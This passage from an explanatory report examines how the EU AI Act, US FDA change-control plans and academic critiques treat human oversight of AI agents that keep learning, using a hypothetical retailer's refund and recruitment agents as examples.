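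If even this is too expensive, the retailer can use an agent that doesn't learn from customers. The retailer would still need someone to approve large payouts and test each new version from the supplier, but it wouldn't need raters.

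## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act specifies what kind of people must oversee certain systems, but not how many supervisors an agent needs. It deals mainly with systems already in use, and much of an agent's learning happens before that.

The Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Refunds are not among them, so most of these duties would not apply to the retailer's refund agent. If the retailer also builds an agent that ranks applicants for its warehouse jobs, that agent is almost certainly high-risk. The retailer would be both its provider, because it developed the agent and put it into service under its own name, and its deployer, because it uses the agent.

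| Situation | Provision | What it asks about people | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and rating before release | Article 2(8) | Nothing, because the Act exempts it | – |
| Testing a high-risk system in the real world | Article 60 | Suitably qualified people oversee the test | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk system in use | Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people can override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
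| High-risk system that learns in use | The same, plus Article 15(4) | The same, with nothing on who may give feedback | The same |
| Any AI system in use | Article 4 | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, weakened on 27 July 2026 |

### The exemption for training before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a company puts the system on the market or into service, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, from the Act's preamble, extends the exemption to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity", which describes most commercial training.

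The retailer could therefore have raters compare 10,000 rankings of past applicants without testing the raters, auditing their judgments or giving anyone the authority to stop the training. The Act's oversight duties would not apply, though data protection and employment law would. Excluding training from the oversight duties is sensible in most cases, since a mistake in a simulation harms nobody and a duty to supervise every practice attempt would delay much harmless research. But the raters' errors can carry over into the released agent.

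Article 10 partly fills this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to use training data that meets quality criteria, including for how they label it. The retailer will struggle to show that it met these criteria if it never recorded who judged what, so it has a reason to keep rating logs during training. The Act still sets no qualifications for raters. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks that stem from development, but it does not specify who may rate or supervise a model in training either.

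### Testing in the real world

The exemption ends when a company tests a high-risk system in the real world. If the retailer lets its agent rank real applicants before release, it has to meet the conditions in AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*. It must send a test plan to the national authority and wait for approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test can last up to six months, and the retailer can extend it by up to another six. Applicants have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

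The provider and any deployer must oversee the test through people who are "suitably qualified in the relevant field" and have the capacity, training and authority to do the job. If "capacity" includes time, this is the closest the Act comes to a rule on staffing, because it would rule out giving one recruiter 2,000 rankings to check in an afternoon.

People must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the agent recommends. A rejection is difficult to reverse once someone else has the job, so the retailer would have to hold back the agent's rejections until a recruiter had looked at them.

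These rules are harder to apply to an agent that learns during the test. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing that gathers data and checks whether the system complies with the law. The definition doesn't mention learning, but training on live cases also gathers data, so a company would be unwise to treat it as exempt development.

An applicant who withdraws can also demand that the retailer permanently delete her personal data. Deleting her file would not undo any training on it. Under Article 60, however, withdrawing does not affect activities already carried out, which suggests that the retailer would not have to retrain the agent. The retailer could avoid the problem by keeping test cases out of training until the test is over.

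Self-driving cars and many robots come under different rules. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle-safety law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same category. It also added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in such products. A state that allows them must require suitably qualified overseers, as in Article 60. It need not require that people can reverse the system's decisions, presumably because some actions, such as a car braking too late, can't be undone.

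For robots, the Commission has to write new safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design rules, including the one on human oversight. But the list of rules to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight. A factory might therefore get a robot that a person can supervise without having a duty under these rules to provide that person. Workplace safety law may impose one.

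### Oversight of systems in use

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and bring the system to a safe stop. AESIA's guide to human oversight quotes the article in full.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must then supply those people, who need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are similar to the four parts of qualification described earlier. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

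Organizations that use the system must keep its logs for at least six months, which is short for an agent that keeps learning. If a retailer's recruiters notice in December that the agent undervalues part-time experience, the cause may be a correction someone made in March, and the retailer may already have deleted the record.

None of these articles sets a supervision ratio. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The Act also does not define competence by a certificate, a test or a set number of training hours, whereas California sets driving-record requirements for people who supervise test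 cars.

An agent that learns in use can also train on the results of its own decisions. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls these feedback loops and requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible. Suppose 100 applicants have a gap in their employment history and 100 do not, and the two groups are equally capable. The agent shortlists 10 people with a gap and 40 without, and recruiters hire half of each shortlist. The data will then show a hiring rate of 5% for people with a gap and 20% for the others. If the retailer trains the agent on this data to predict who gets hired, the agent will probably shortlist even fewer people with gaps next month. The retailer could weaken the loop by having recruiters shortlist some applicants without seeing the agent's rankings.

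Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who tamper with training data. This requirement doesn't cover a recruiter who honestly misunderstands the job, and the article doesn't specify who is fit to correct a learning agent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article more generally.

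The EU AI Act relies partly on monitoring after release to catch problems that design and testing miss. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

### Later dates and a weaker duty to train staff

Articles 14, 15 and 26 do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment (to 2 December 2027) and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (to 2 August 2028). The European Parliament and Council give the late arrival of standards and national authorities as the reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

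The postponement does not cover Article 60, which is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are postponed, so authorities may find Article 60 hard to enforce before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear how this exemption applies to an agent that keeps learning. If the retailer puts its recruitment agent into service in November 2027 and retrains it every month, the agent's behaviour could change a great deal while its design stays the same. The retailer might argue that Articles 14 and 26 never apply, and a regulator might reply that the retraining is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

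The AI literacy duty applies to all providers and deployers, including the retailer that uses the refund agent. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, an amendment has required them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course might be enough for the refund clerks, but probably not for recruiters who oversee the high-risk agent once Article 26 applies, because the amendment did not change that article's requirements for competence and training.

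### What counts as proof

Most of the proof will probably be documents. AESIA's guide, which is not binding and predates the amendment, lists 32 of them. Twenty-four cover eight topics, such as risk, data and cybersecurity. Each topic has a statement of what the deployer needs, a manual on how the system meets those needs, and a manual for the screen people use to monitor it. The other eight documents cover how the organisation governs the system, how much autonomy the system has, how to stop it and how to run tests with planted errors.

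The list includes a manual describing the planted-error tests, but it does not include the test results. An organisation could therefore produce all 32 documents without knowing whether its supervisors catch mistakes.

Other advice in the guide would produce better evidence. It recommends assessing people after training, and paying special attention to training whenever there is a new version of the data or model, which for a learning agent could be every month. It also recommends that the system record both what the AI proposed and what the person finally did.

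Suppose these records show that recruiters changed 80 of 4,000 rankings. That 2% override rate proves little by itself. But if the recruiters also caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the retailer could say that they probably catch between 67% and 89% of such errors under test conditions. A regulator could check that claim and ask for new figures after a major update.

For high-risk systems, the guide generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. This suits an agent that ranks applicants but is harder to apply to one that carries out long chains of actions, for which the *Singapore Consensus* considers individual approval impossible. AESIA also has a guide to robustness, which includes a section on how to limit any decline in the accuracy of systems that continue to learn.

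Standards should eventually make these expectations more precise. A company that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. AESIA's oversight guide refers to prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025. The series also includes another draft, prEN 18229-3. Companies can use draft European standards, marked "prEN", to prepare but not to claim this legal presumption.

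ISO/IEC 42105 is an international project to develop guidance on human oversight. Such guidance is voluntary, and an ISO document creates the presumption of conformity only if European standards bodies adopt it for that purpose.

Which authority checks the proof depends on who built the agent. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and an agent based on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company, with some exceptions. The AI Office can inspect premises, appoint outside experts, order access to the system and make the company keep relevant data. If the retailer bought a recruitment agent from such a company, a national authority would supervise the retailer's use of it.

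An outside body must also assess some high-risk systems before release. The amendment created one code for bodies that assess systems that learn from their environment and another for bodies that assess agents. A body approved to assess ordinary text software is therefore not automatically qualified to assess an agent.

### Approving changes in advance

US rules for medical devices deal more directly with systems that change after approval. Normally, a company that significantly changes an approved device has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The company has to describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release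 them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it for two more makes of scanner. In its plan, the company could commit to testing each new version on 1,000 scans not used in training, 200 of them from stroke patients. It would release a version only if the software found at least 184 of the 200 strokes and wrongly flagged at most 80 of the other 800 scans. The company could release a version that passed without a new application. If it later wanted the software to recommend treatment, it would have to apply again, because a plan cannot change a device's purpose.

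The guidance also allows for updates that the software makes automatically. A plan gives the regulator something definite to judge before the device learns anything new, but it works only for changes that somebody can foresee. An agent that learns from open-ended use may change in ways that the plan does not cover.

The EU AI Act similarly excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its original assessment from its definition of "substantial modification", so a learning system can change within those limits without a new assessment. The main difference for the retailer is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan in advance, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent in the EU assesses its own system. The FDA's guidance doesn't set a supervision ratio either.

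### Do oversight duties help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, yet the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and its supplier shift blame onto the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

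Good evidence shows that people often fail at this work. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one tester in seven refused a dangerous command. The Tempe crash only partly supports the point about blame, because the NTSB criticised Uber as well as the driver. Green's argument concerns government algorithms, many of which advise officials, so it applies less well to a supervisor who can see a robot arm drifting towards the edge of a table and stop it.

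Defenders of oversight duties reply that somebody has to be responsible for a system's mistakes. Without Article 26, the retailer could leave its recruitment agent to a trainee who has no power to overrule it, and then blame the software for the decision. Once the article applies, leaving the agent to such a trainee will be illegal, with a maximum fine for large companies of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty rests on the organisation, not the trainee, which answers part of Green's concern about blame.

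The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are often unreliable. He concludes that the rules should build in distrust of them, for example by requiring overseers to justify their decisions.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case to public review before adopting the system. People who want testable duties ask for similar evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green would not let the agency go ahead, whereas the AI Act does not explicitly require a test of the people who will oversee a system.

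A regulator could still ask for a test, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies when the retailer would have to repeat the test after the agent changes.
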